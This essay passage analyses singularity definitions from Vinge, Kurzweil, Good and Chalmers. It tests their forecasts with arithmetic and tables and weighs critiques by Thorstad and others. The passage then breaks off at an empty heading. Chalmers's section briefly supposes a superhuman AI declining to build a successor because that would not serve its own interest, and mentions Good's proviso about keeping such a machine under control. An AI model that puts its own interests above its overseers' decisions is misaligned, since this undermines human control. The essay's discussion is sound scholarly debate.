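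This is a good answer to the claim "completely unknowable", but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Insects are adapted to large animals because, over an immense number of generations, natural selection killed those whose models of them were wrong. Moths have not adapted to electric lamps in this way, so they circle them until exhausted. People meeting a superhuman mind for the first time would be more like the moth than the cockroach, although they can think about the meeting beforehand.

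By the second day of the discussion, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected the same change within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted an analysis to support that. Nine days later, having received none, he gave up and wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

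That summary is a little unfair because it leaves out the second of Vinge's two points, but that point had become so mild that it was easy to leave out. Steam power and antibiotics also brought big changes, and "less understandable" doesn't specify how much less.

### The receding horizon

If the singularity is the limit of what people can foresee, it may be like the horizon at sea, which nobody ever reaches. The Extropian FAQ raises this objection, and Michael Lorrey made it at length in the discussion among Finney and colleagues. He argued that as people become more intelligent, they can also see further ahead, so the singularity would always lie in the future. He added that for some people alive in 1998, the civilisation of the internet was already beyond the singularity.

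Suppose the singularity is the point beyond which we can't make useful forecasts, and that such forecasts always reach twenty years ahead. Someone living in 2026 would place the singularity in 2046, and someone living in 2036 would place it in 2056. It would always be twenty years away, so the word would not refer to any particular event.

Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, earlier changes were within the natural flexibility of the human mind, while this one might be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same person makes the whole journey. It would be strange to say that a four-cell embryo's horizon moves as it becomes a child.

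The reply about flexibility is the stronger of the two, and simple arithmetic makes it more precise. The key question is whether the distance to the horizon shrinks.

| Year | Distance stays the same | Distance shrinks by six months a year | Limit fixed at 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2036 | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| 2046 | 20 years | 10 years | 0 |
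| 2066 | 20 years | 0 | – |

Lorrey's objection holds only if the first of these patterns is the true one, which is an empirical question. It also assumes that the observer improves along with the technology, whereas Vinge's claim was mainly about people as they are now. If ordinary people with ordinary brains could forecast twenty years ahead in 2026 but only one year ahead in 2045, they would have lost a real ability, however far ahead an enhanced person could forecast. The definition therefore withstands the objection once it specifies who is forecasting, but Vinge's short statements of it don't.

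### Markets and weather

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who did early work on digital money, objected that unpredictability is too common to define a singularity. Nobody can predict share prices or the weather a month from now, so by Vinge's definition both would be never-ending singularities. Futurists already have a poor record, so an unpredictable future would be nothing new. The SF Encyclopedia reports a related suggestion, that earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted today's life of phones and constant connection.

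The best reply is that there are different degrees of ignorance. No forecaster can say whether it will rain in Leeds on 14 July next year, but any of them can say that the temperature won't reach 60°C, and roughly how often it rains there in July. Similarly, nobody knows tomorrow's share prices, but investors know that shares have risen over the long run and that crashes happen more often than they would if returns followed a bell curve. In both cases, people can predict the range of outcomes even though they can't predict the details. People in 2026 could not give even the range for the time after a singularity of Vinge's kind, because they don't know whether anyone would still be living in Leeds.

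Szabo replied that few people in the 1440s imagined a society in which most adults could read, and few in the early 1950s expected the sexual revolution. Qualitative surprises like these have happened for centuries, and nobody calls them singularities. He is right that surprise alone can't support Vinge's case. Vinge must also claim that questions people can now answer reliably would stop having reliable answers. Printing did not have that effect on most questions, since a farmer in 1440 could still have correctly predicted that his grandchildren would eat bread, pay taxes and bury their parents.

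A world too complicated for anyone to understand can still be predictable, so complexity alone doesn't meet Vinge's definition. Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the discussion, had heard that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and concluded that large companies are already superhuman in this sense. But passengers could confidently predict that a 747 would land where the ticket said, because they knew what the airline was trying to do and that it was good at doing it.

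### A version that forecasters could test

A testable version of Vinge's claim is that forecasters' accuracy on specific questions falls as AI becomes more capable. The questions need to be of the same kind every year, such as whether British unemployment will be above 5% in five years, or whether a given company will still exist then. Otherwise accuracy might fall only because the questions had become harder.

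The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, and the score is the average penalty. Someone who says 90% every time and is right nine times in ten scores

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 represents complete ignorance. The strong claim, "completely unknowable", implies that even the best forecasters would score no better than 0.25. The mild claim implies only that scores would get worse. If scores on five-year questions stayed near 0.09 while machines overtook people in one field after another, that would be evidence against both claims.

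Two comparisons would help to separate the effect of AI from other causes of worse forecasts, such as a war or a pandemic. A defender should predict that accuracy will fall more on questions that AI affects heavily, such as the price of legal advice, than on questions it hardly affects, such as the number of earthquakes. The organisers should also score people who use AI separately from people who don't, because Vinge's claim is chiefly about people who don't, and Lorrey's argument suggests that those who do will keep up.

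The evidence so far is indirect and mixed. The FAI post on the American economy found that growth stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024. Computers improved enormously over those years, yet extending the old trend would have predicted growth about as well at the end as at the beginning. Weather forecasts have improved, largely because of faster computers, so more capable machines can lengthen the period we can predict as well as shorten it. However, AI arrived ten years before the date Modis had forecast for the next great milestone. We would expect such an error if AI makes the future harder to predict, but a single error is also unsurprising in a forecast based on 28 data points.

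None of these cases involved a mind greater than a human one, which Vinge's definition requires. Worse scores over the next few years would be weak evidence for his view, because any period of rapid change could produce them even without such a mind. It would be much stronger evidence against his view if scores held steady after machines had surpassed people in most fields.

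## Kurzweil's definition: accelerating change with a date

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works on AI at Google, defines the singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He thinks people can already say meaningful things about when it will start and what life will be like afterwards.

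Speed is the only part of the definition that can be measured, and only once someone has chosen what to measure. The price of computing is a good choice, because anyone can look up what a machine did and what it cost. Kurzweil also uses a much vaguer quantity, the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in basic technical approach, which he says doubles every decade. He predicted that by 2014 the world would have made another twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate. Nobody can check this, because a year of progress is not a unit. Depth has no unit either. Irreversibility is clearer, but farming and electricity have already transformed human life irreversibly, so the definition needs a number for "so fast" to distinguish the singularity from earlier changes.

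Kurzweil told Science Friday that in 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test and do anything a human can do. (In the Turing test, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which.) He puts the singularity itself in 2045. In *So what is the singularity?*, he says the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

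Kurzweil keeps both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He notes that the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus also reached 2029 in May 2022 and later moved as early as 2026. By July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, on either side of Kurzweil's 2029.

His account of 2045 has changed more. He now describes the singularity as the event in which people merge with AI by connecting the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud. He calls the word a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a change, which brings him closer to Vinge. He also predicts a smaller change. In an earlier statement, which *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reproduces, people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. In the 2024 book, they extend their minds "many millions-fold".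 He has kept the 2045 date, although a target perhaps a hundred times lower should be reached several years sooner.

### From the law to the rupture

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, Kurzweil claims that a "law of accelerating returns" makes the singularity inevitable. That is a strong claim, but the law does at least give his definition some premises. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues roughly as follows:

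1. An evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to create the next, so it progresses exponentially.
2. Its "returns", such as the speed or cheapness of what it produces, grow exponentially too.
3. As the process becomes more effective, people put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially.
4. When one method is exhausted, another replaces it and growth continues.
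5. Technology is an evolutionary process, a continuation of biological evolution.
6. So technological change will become fast and profound enough to be "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, turns the first three premises into equations. V is the computing power that a given sum buys, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

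V = c₁W

W' = c₂V

Together these give W' = c₁c₂W. This is the economic-chain equation with p = 1, so the exponential growth depends on both steps being exactly proportional. Kurzweil considers the first equation conservative because inventions multiply one another's effects, as when a better circuit and a better algorithm each speed up the same computer. That argument is fair, but the second equation is less safe. If the easy discoveries come first, doubling the computing power less than doubles the rate of discovery, and growth could be slower than exponential.

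For the third premise, the appendix adds resources, N, which grow exponentially:

W' = c₂NV

The result is "double exponential" growth. For example, suppose computing power doubles every two years and the resources devoted to improving it double every ten. After ten years computing power doubles every year, and after twenty it doubles every six months. This assumes that resources keep growing and that twice the money buys twice the discoveries.

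Even double exponential growth never becomes infinite. The economic-chain equation with p = 2 does, but Kurzweil rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He therefore acknowledges that his mathematics contains no rupture, and expects growth to look like one only to people who have not enhanced their brains.

The conclusion therefore needs another premise, that unenhanced people can follow change only up to some maximum speed. With it, the argument works, because a quantity that keeps growing exponentially will pass any fixed level. The argument doesn't establish when change will pass that speed, and it fails if growth stops first.

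The fourth premise is meant to rule that out. Computing has gone through five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Four successful transitions are decent evidence about computing but not about technology in general. Airliners today fly about as fast as they did in 1960, and Concorde, the faster successor, retired in 2003. In 2001 Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, but in 2024 he still described their physical limits as being in the future. The transition to a sixth method is therefore untested. Unless the premise sets a deadline for that transition, a defender can always say that it is only late.

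Kurzweil also argues that progress need not be limited to the speed of human thought. He says that scientists who were a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. The speed alone would be enough, since a million hours is 114 years, but only if research consisted entirely of thinking. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however quickly the scientists think.

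### Where the knee comes from

Kurzweil says exponential growth is barely noticeable until the "knee of the curve", after which it turns explosive. But the position of the knee depends on where the chart ends. Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, as he says the rate of paradigm shifts does, and that readers first notice the curve rising when it reaches 5% of its final height. The knee will then appear about 43 years before the end of the chart, whatever year the chart ends.

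| Last year on the chart | Apparent knee |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 1907 |
| 2000 | 1957 |
| 2050 | 2007 |
| 2100 | 2057 |

The knee of the curve is always 43 years before the right-hand edge of the chart. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 that the curve had begun to steepen sharply in the early 2020s. Both remarks are natural for someone looking at a chart that ends a few decades ahead, and neither reflects a change in the growth itself.

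Kurzweil's own parable includes a fixed limit, which his definition lacks. A man goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of his lake. A few weeks and seven doublings later, they cover all of it and his fish are dead. The crisis has a date only because the lake has a finite size. On an endless lake, the lily pads would double in the same way, but no particular week would stand out.

Kurzweil dates the singularity by comparing computing power with the total of human brainpower. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his calculation. He puts a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and the human race at 10^26, equivalent to ten billion brains. He projects that the world will spend $10^12 a year on computing by 2030. In the early 2030s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second, so each year's new machines will match the combined power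 of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26, so each year's new machines will have a billion times that combined power. Kurzweil places the singularity in the mid-2040s because he thinks the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s will not be profound enough.

AI Impacts objects that the billionfold threshold seems arbitrary. It might serve as an upper limit by which something disruptive should have happened, but it is unclear why doubling the planet's brainpower in a single year would not be disruptive enough. This objection is strong because the date depends almost entirely on the threshold. The table assumes that $1,000 bought one brain's worth of computing in 2023, as the appendix forecast, and that spending stays at $10^12 a year.

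| New computing each year, compared with all human brains | If price-performance doubles every year | If it doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 | 2027 |
| 1,000 times | 2036 | 2041 |
| 1 million times | 2046 | 2054 |
| 1 billion times | 2056 | 2067 |

A threshold of a thousand instead of a billion would make the singularity at least 20 years earlier. Neither column reaches a billion by 2045. That would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, and even the appendix's double exponential formula doesn't reach a billion until about 2049.

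AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil doesn't show the software will arrive on the same schedule as the hardware, though he agrees that hardware is not enough and that software matters even more. He argues that brain scans and models of the brain are improving exponentially, but he doesn't measure how much further they have to improve.

### The price of computing

The best evidence for the law, and the main evidence for the third premise, is the record of how much computing power a given sum has bought. In 2001 Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His line curved upwards because the doubling time was shrinking. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

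The version in the 2024 book covers programmable computers from 1939 to 2023, and Kurzweil describes the line as "roughly straight". In 2023, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months. He also says that a dollar bought 1.6 trillion times as much in 2023 as in 1959. Together, the two figures imply a doubling about every 20 months between 1959 and 2005.

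So growth has sped up a little on the newer series, but much less than the law requires. Doubling every year from 2005 would have multiplied computing per dollar by about 260,000 by 2023. The appendix's formula gives about 220,000, roughly twenty times the actual gain. The comparison is rough, because the two series use different machines and Kurzweil chose both, but the gap in his own figures is too large to ignore.

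The simple exponential has held up very well. Few technologies improve 11,200-fold in 18 years, and Kurzweil predicted continued exponential growth when many people expected the end of Moore's law to stop it. The cost of reading a person's genome has fallen even faster, by about 33,000-fold. But the second exponential has failed, and the 2045 date depends on it. In Big Think's undated interview *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said information technologies would be a million times more powerful within 20 years and a billion times within 25. At one doubling every 16 months, computing per dollar improves about 33,000-fold in 20 years and 440,000-fold in 25.

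Under the threshold table's generous assumptions, even with a doubling every 16 months, the new machines built in 2045 would have about 9,000 times the power of all human brains. Kurzweil could therefore miss his threshold by a factor of 100,000 and still be right to expect a highly unusual decade. But cheap computing is only an input, and Nordhaus found little sign in his tests that earlier falls in its price had sped up growth in the whole economy.

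### Milestones since the Big Bang

Kurzweil charted major events in biology and technology to show that the law covers more than computers. Each point plots how long ago an event happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line.

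A straight line at this angle means that each wait is a fixed fraction of the time left before some date, which is hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil takes the line as evidence of exponential growth and rejects hyperbolic growth in his appendix, so the chart is inconsistent with his equations.

The pattern in the chart may also reflect memory more than history. The milestones of a house in Leeds might be the settlement of the area 1,000 years ago, a farm on the site 300 years ago, the house itself 100 years ago, an extension 30 years ago, a new kitchen 10 years ago, a new boiler 3 years ago and a repainted hall last year. The gaps between them are 700, 200, 70, 20, 7 and 2 years, which form an almost perfect straight line on Kurzweil's chart. The line appears because the owners remember the last few years in more detail, not because change to the house is accelerating. A list made in 1950 would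 have included minor work from the years just before 1950 instead.

Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He combined fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan, and found the same trend in all of them. Modis's 28 milestones show it too. This addresses the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the lists. Combining lists reduces random differences between their authors, yet if all the authors are modern humans who know the recent past best, the combined list will still overrepresent recent events. The lists also overlap, since two of the fifteen are by Modis.

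Kurzweil's chart is also biased by its subject, human ancestry. It goes from mammals to primates, apes, the human family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group is a branch of the one before, so the steps become finer as they approach the person drawing the chart. A chart of beetle ancestry would have its recent milestones in quite different places. A good test would be to apply the same method to lists that scholars compiled in 1900. If those also pointed to a singularity shortly after their own time, the pattern would be an illusion.

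The historian Andrey Korotayev takes the milestones seriously but reaches a different conclusion from Kurzweil. His series, as Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, describes it, runs from the origin of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. In slides from a talk, Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, fits it with a formula that is almost exactly hyperbolic:

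milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003

where t is the year. The fit accounts for 99.89% of the variation. That sounds overwhelming, but the same dates determine both the rate of milestones and the time left before 2029, so a close fit is easy to get. The house in Leeds would score nearly as well.

The formula predicts a milestone about every thousand years at the time of Christ, every century around 1830, every ten years in 2009 and almost every year now. It predicts five or six more milestones between the arrival of the internet in 1995 and October 2026, but Modis counts one, artificial intelligence.

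Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, does not expect these milestones. He sees no reason to expect, as Kurzweil does, that technology will speed up by many orders of magnitude near the singular date. He thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which change slows down over the long term. The missing milestones fit this reading better than Kurzweil's. The formula alone can't support it, because a hyperbola has no inflection point, but world population's departure from its own hyperbola provides some support.

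Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, finds it significant that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated a turning point around the middle of this century. The dates vary more than that suggests, since Korotayev's slides also include a Russian calculation that gives 2004. If memory produces the pattern, researchers working around 2000 should all get dates not far from 2000, so the rough agreement is weak evidence that anything will happen then.

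### Marking the predictions

Kurzweil's reputation rests partly on his record. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reports that, by his own count, 86% of his 147 predictions since the 1990s have been accurate. Because he also decided the borderline cases himself, the table compares some of his dated claims with what happened. Five come from his 2005 book, one is his 1999 Turing test forecast, and the last is a claim from his 2024 book that Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) singles out.

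| Prediction | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer has the raw power of a human brain (10^16 calculations per second) | 2010 | A year late: Japan's K computer reached it in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys that much power | 2023 | Late: about a twentieth of it in 2023, if his formula was right for 2005 and computing per dollar then grew 11,200-fold |
| Drugs let people eat as much as they like without gaining weight | 2015 | Wrong: the popular drugs of the 2020s mainly reduce appetite |
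| Scientists understand in detail how every region of the brain works | 2025 | Wrong |
| Nanotechnology makes almost any product from cheap raw materials | 2020s | No such device so far |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year | 2030 | Open |

The deadlines for four of these forecasts have clearly passed. A strict grader would count none of them as correct, while one who allowed a few extra years would count the first and perhaps the second. Four forecasts are too small a sample to compare with his 86%, but they show how much the score depends on the grader's strictness. His hardware forecasts were much closer than those that depended on biology advancing as quickly.

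Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks far more plausible now than it did in 1999, when many observers thought no machine would ever pass the test. It may come true for reasons he only partly foresaw. In 2005 he expected the software to come from scanning the brain and working out its principles, and he told Big Think that scientists would finish that work by 2029. Much of the brain remains unexplained, and the language models that have made his forecast more credible learned mostly from text.

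## Good and Chalmers: the intelligence explosion as a numbered argument

Kurzweil's case depends on trends that anyone can plot, but the statistician I. J. Good's argument requires only one machine that is better than people at designing machines. Good published the idea in 1965, in three sentences that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes at the start of *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*.

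Good's first sentence is a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The second sentence adds a premise, that designing machines is one of those activities, and concludes that such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The third sentence draws a further conclusion, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. (Good added a proviso, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.)

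The definition supports only one step of this. If people built the machine and it designs better than they do, it can build something better than any machine they could build, including itself. But because the definition compares machines only with people, it doesn't guarantee that the second machine will be a better designer than the first, or that the third will improve on the second by as much.

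A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks exposed the gap with a parody, which Chalmers (2012) repeats in *The Singularity: A Reply*. If we taught someone to teach better than every existing teacher, this superteacher could train even better ones, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that we could train the first superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who teach 10% better, since pupils' brains have limits. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody has to explain why designing machines is different.

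### Chalmers's version

Chalmers wanted opponents to be able to say exactly which premise they reject:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI | An artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human |
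| AI+ | One more intelligent than the most intelligent human |
| AI++ | One at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse |
| Before long | Within centuries |
| Soon after | Within decades |
| Before too long | One "before long" plus two "soon afters" |
| Defeater | Anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems |

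Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a system can count as intelligent whether or not it is conscious. He treats speed as separate from intelligence, so a machine that thinks the same thoughts twice as fast is no more intelligent. He uses "human" to mean people as they are now, and counts someone with a brain implant as artificial.

The argument is valid. If AI takes 200 years and the next two steps take 50 years each, AI++ arrives within 300 years, provided no defeater appears in any of the three periods.

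Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to matter because intelligence is already rising, with IQ scores going up by three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ but would fall far short of the gap in intelligence between a person and a mouse.

### What the defeater clause costs

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. In an essay for IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, he complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. He also took "absent defeaters" to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". Chalmers's paper defines all three terms and restricts what counts as a defeater. Chalmers saw that if anything that prevented a singularity counted, his conclusion would be nearly trivial, because it would claim only that there will be a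 singularity unless something prevents it.

Chalmers divides his defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters include wars, accidents and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters arise when people or machines do not want to build a more intelligent successor, or when someone stops them. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are more likely. For example, an AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that a successor would not be in its own interest. He is less sure that governments could hold the technology back indefinitely. When he raised the question at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try, for fear that a foreign power would develop it first.

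Even with this restriction, the clause makes the argument harder to test. Suppose AI+ exists in 2100 but AI++ still does not in 2300. A defender could say that the machines lacked the motivation to build successors, or that they ran short of energy. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. The clearest evidence against the third premise would be AI+ systems that spent decades trying to build successors, with plenty of energy and money, and produced nothing much better than themselves, but nobody can observe this until AI+ exists.

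### The first two premises

The first of Chalmers's two arguments that there will be AI is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that a good enough emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that any ordinary computer program could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be an ordinary program, and that if the brain uses unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could use them too. He leaves open one objection, that something non-physical helps to control behaviour, though he sees little evidence for it.

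His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people who can plan should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in their commentary on the paper that intelligence may have evolved on only one planet in a trillion. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will be living on a planet where it did, so we can infer little about the difficulty from our own existence. Chalmers found the objection serious enough to give the evolutionary argument only a secondary role in his reply.

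In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised if it came within three decades. The Metaculus forecast of 2032 for the first general AI system falls well within that period. His first premise therefore looks more likely to be true than when he wrote, mainly because of progress in machine learning, one of several possible routes he had listed.

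For the second premise, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He points out that biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. A more accurate brain emulation would not be more intelligent either, though researchers could run it faster or experiment with changes to it. Machine learning is a better candidate, because researchers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

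Chalmers says the rest follows immediately from the definition of "extendible", but it doesn't quite. AI needs only the intelligence of an average human, while AI+ has to surpass every human. A method that produces AI might improve easily for a while and then stall before it reaches AI+. This gap is small compared with the one in the third premise, but it means that "soon after" depends on how far a method can be extended, as well as on whether it can be extended at all.

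### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's explosion. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. The argument then runs:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Absent defeaters, each AIₙ will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ.
3. Enough steps of this size lead to AI++.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases may approach a limit. Chalmers answered that the definition of δ excludes such a series. That is correct, but the question then becomes whether step 2 is true.

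Step 2 depends on the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions that this could fail if, for example, a 10% gain led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table below shows that case and two others. The most intelligent human scores 100, and AI++ scores 10,000, because Chalmers uses 100 times human intelligence as an example.

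| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain shrinks by a twentieth each time | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 116 |
| 5 | 161 | 154 | 121 |
| 10 | 259 | 216 | 121 |
| 20 | 673 | 346 | 121 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 603 | 121 |
| Limit | none | 704 | 121 |

With constant gains, the 49th generation is the first to pass 10,000. When the gains halve, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the best human, and nearly all of that comes in the first five generations. In the middle column, the second gain is 9.5% instead of 10%, a difference researchers would be unlikely to notice, yet intelligence never gets much beyond seven times the human level. So it would be hard to distinguish an explosion from a slow approach to a limit using evidence from the first few generations. Machines seven times as intelligent as the best human would still transform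 the world, but they would not be AI++ on this scale.

The third premise also allows only decades, and 49 generations at two years each would take 98 years. Chalmers assumes that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain, which should shorten each generation. In the extreme case, which he calls a speed explosion, every machine works twice as fast as its maker. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. The laws of physics would stop this at some point. A speed explosion would also only bring the right-hand column to 121 sooner.

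But speed might make up for a good deal of missing intelligence. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in a second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks it would be as far above us as we are above a dog, or perhaps even a mouse.

### Which scale, and which ability

Whether gains are proportional depends on how people score intelligence. If four successive machines score 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, every gain is tenfold. Someone who scored the same machines by the number of zeros would get 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the gains would shrink from 50% to 33% and then 25%. The thesis holds on the first scale but not the second. Chalmers acknowledges this and reasonably asks for a scale that fits our ordinary judgements of intelligence, but those judgements are not much use for deciding whether one superhuman machine is twice as intelligent as another.

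He therefore gives a second version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build still better ones. It also requires another ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to rise with the first. If the first explodes, so does the second. He sums up the requirements as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation".

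This version is easier to test because people can measure programming ability. It also shows how an explosion could disappoint, since machines could become enormously better at programming but hardly better at making peace or curing disease. Chalmers thinks an explosion in scientific ability is more plausible than one in happiness. He adds that the designers would not need to be happy themselves, as long as they could create happy systems and chose to.

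### Thorstad's case for slowing down

Chalmers thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, focuses on it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that machines may approach human intelligence and doubts only what is supposed to happen next. The hypothesis he disputes, taken from Eden and colleagues, has three parts: a quantity (general intelligence), accelerating growth in it, and a resulting break in human history.

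He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so believing in it requires extraordinary evidence. Research normally gets harder as it goes on because the easy discoveries are made first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law only by spending far more on research, because its productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Machines might do research faster than people, but they too would find it harder as the easy discoveries ran out.

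Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, and thinks a single one would be enough to slow progress. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

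Thorstad finds very little support for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's paper. Chalmers observes that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was small, yet it led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but did not design computers. Finally, he questions why the difference in design ability should be called small if Turing designed so much more than other people.

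These are good objections, and Chalmers's example can't support a claim about 49 generations. But they don't defeat his conclusion, which is weaker than the claim Thorstad attacks. Thorstad notes that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, far too slow for an explosion. At the same rate, it would increase a hundredfold in about 233 years. The third premise, which allows only decades, would then be false, but AI++ would still arrive within centuries.

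### Bostrom's equation

Thorstad's other main target is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which contains a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is quality-adjusted design effort. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If machines do the designing, their effort might rise in proportion to their intelligence. Intelligence would then grow exponentially if recalcitrance stayed constant. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that each doubling of intelligence halves recalcitrance. In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

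He bases the assumption on Moore's law. If capacity doubled every eighteen months while designers put in the same effort, each additional unit of capacity must have become easier to gain. Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold and that the evidence therefore points to rising recalcitrance.

That inference is doubtful. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-millionfold. By 2014, eighteen times the effort was adding about three million times as many transistors a year, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. Only the effort per doubling rose, and Bostrom does not define recalcitrance that way. With these figures, growth would still be hyperbolic if machines did the designing and their intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors.

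Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The chess and Go results are weak evidence because ratings are a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten. Measured by that ratio, chess programs have improved exponentially.

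Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that shows exponential gains. This is one, although a program that beats another by ten points to one is not obviously ten times as intelligent. His examples from weather and protein folding don't have this flaw, but none of the five tasks measures the ability to improve AI, which an explosion requires.

### Replies to Thorstad

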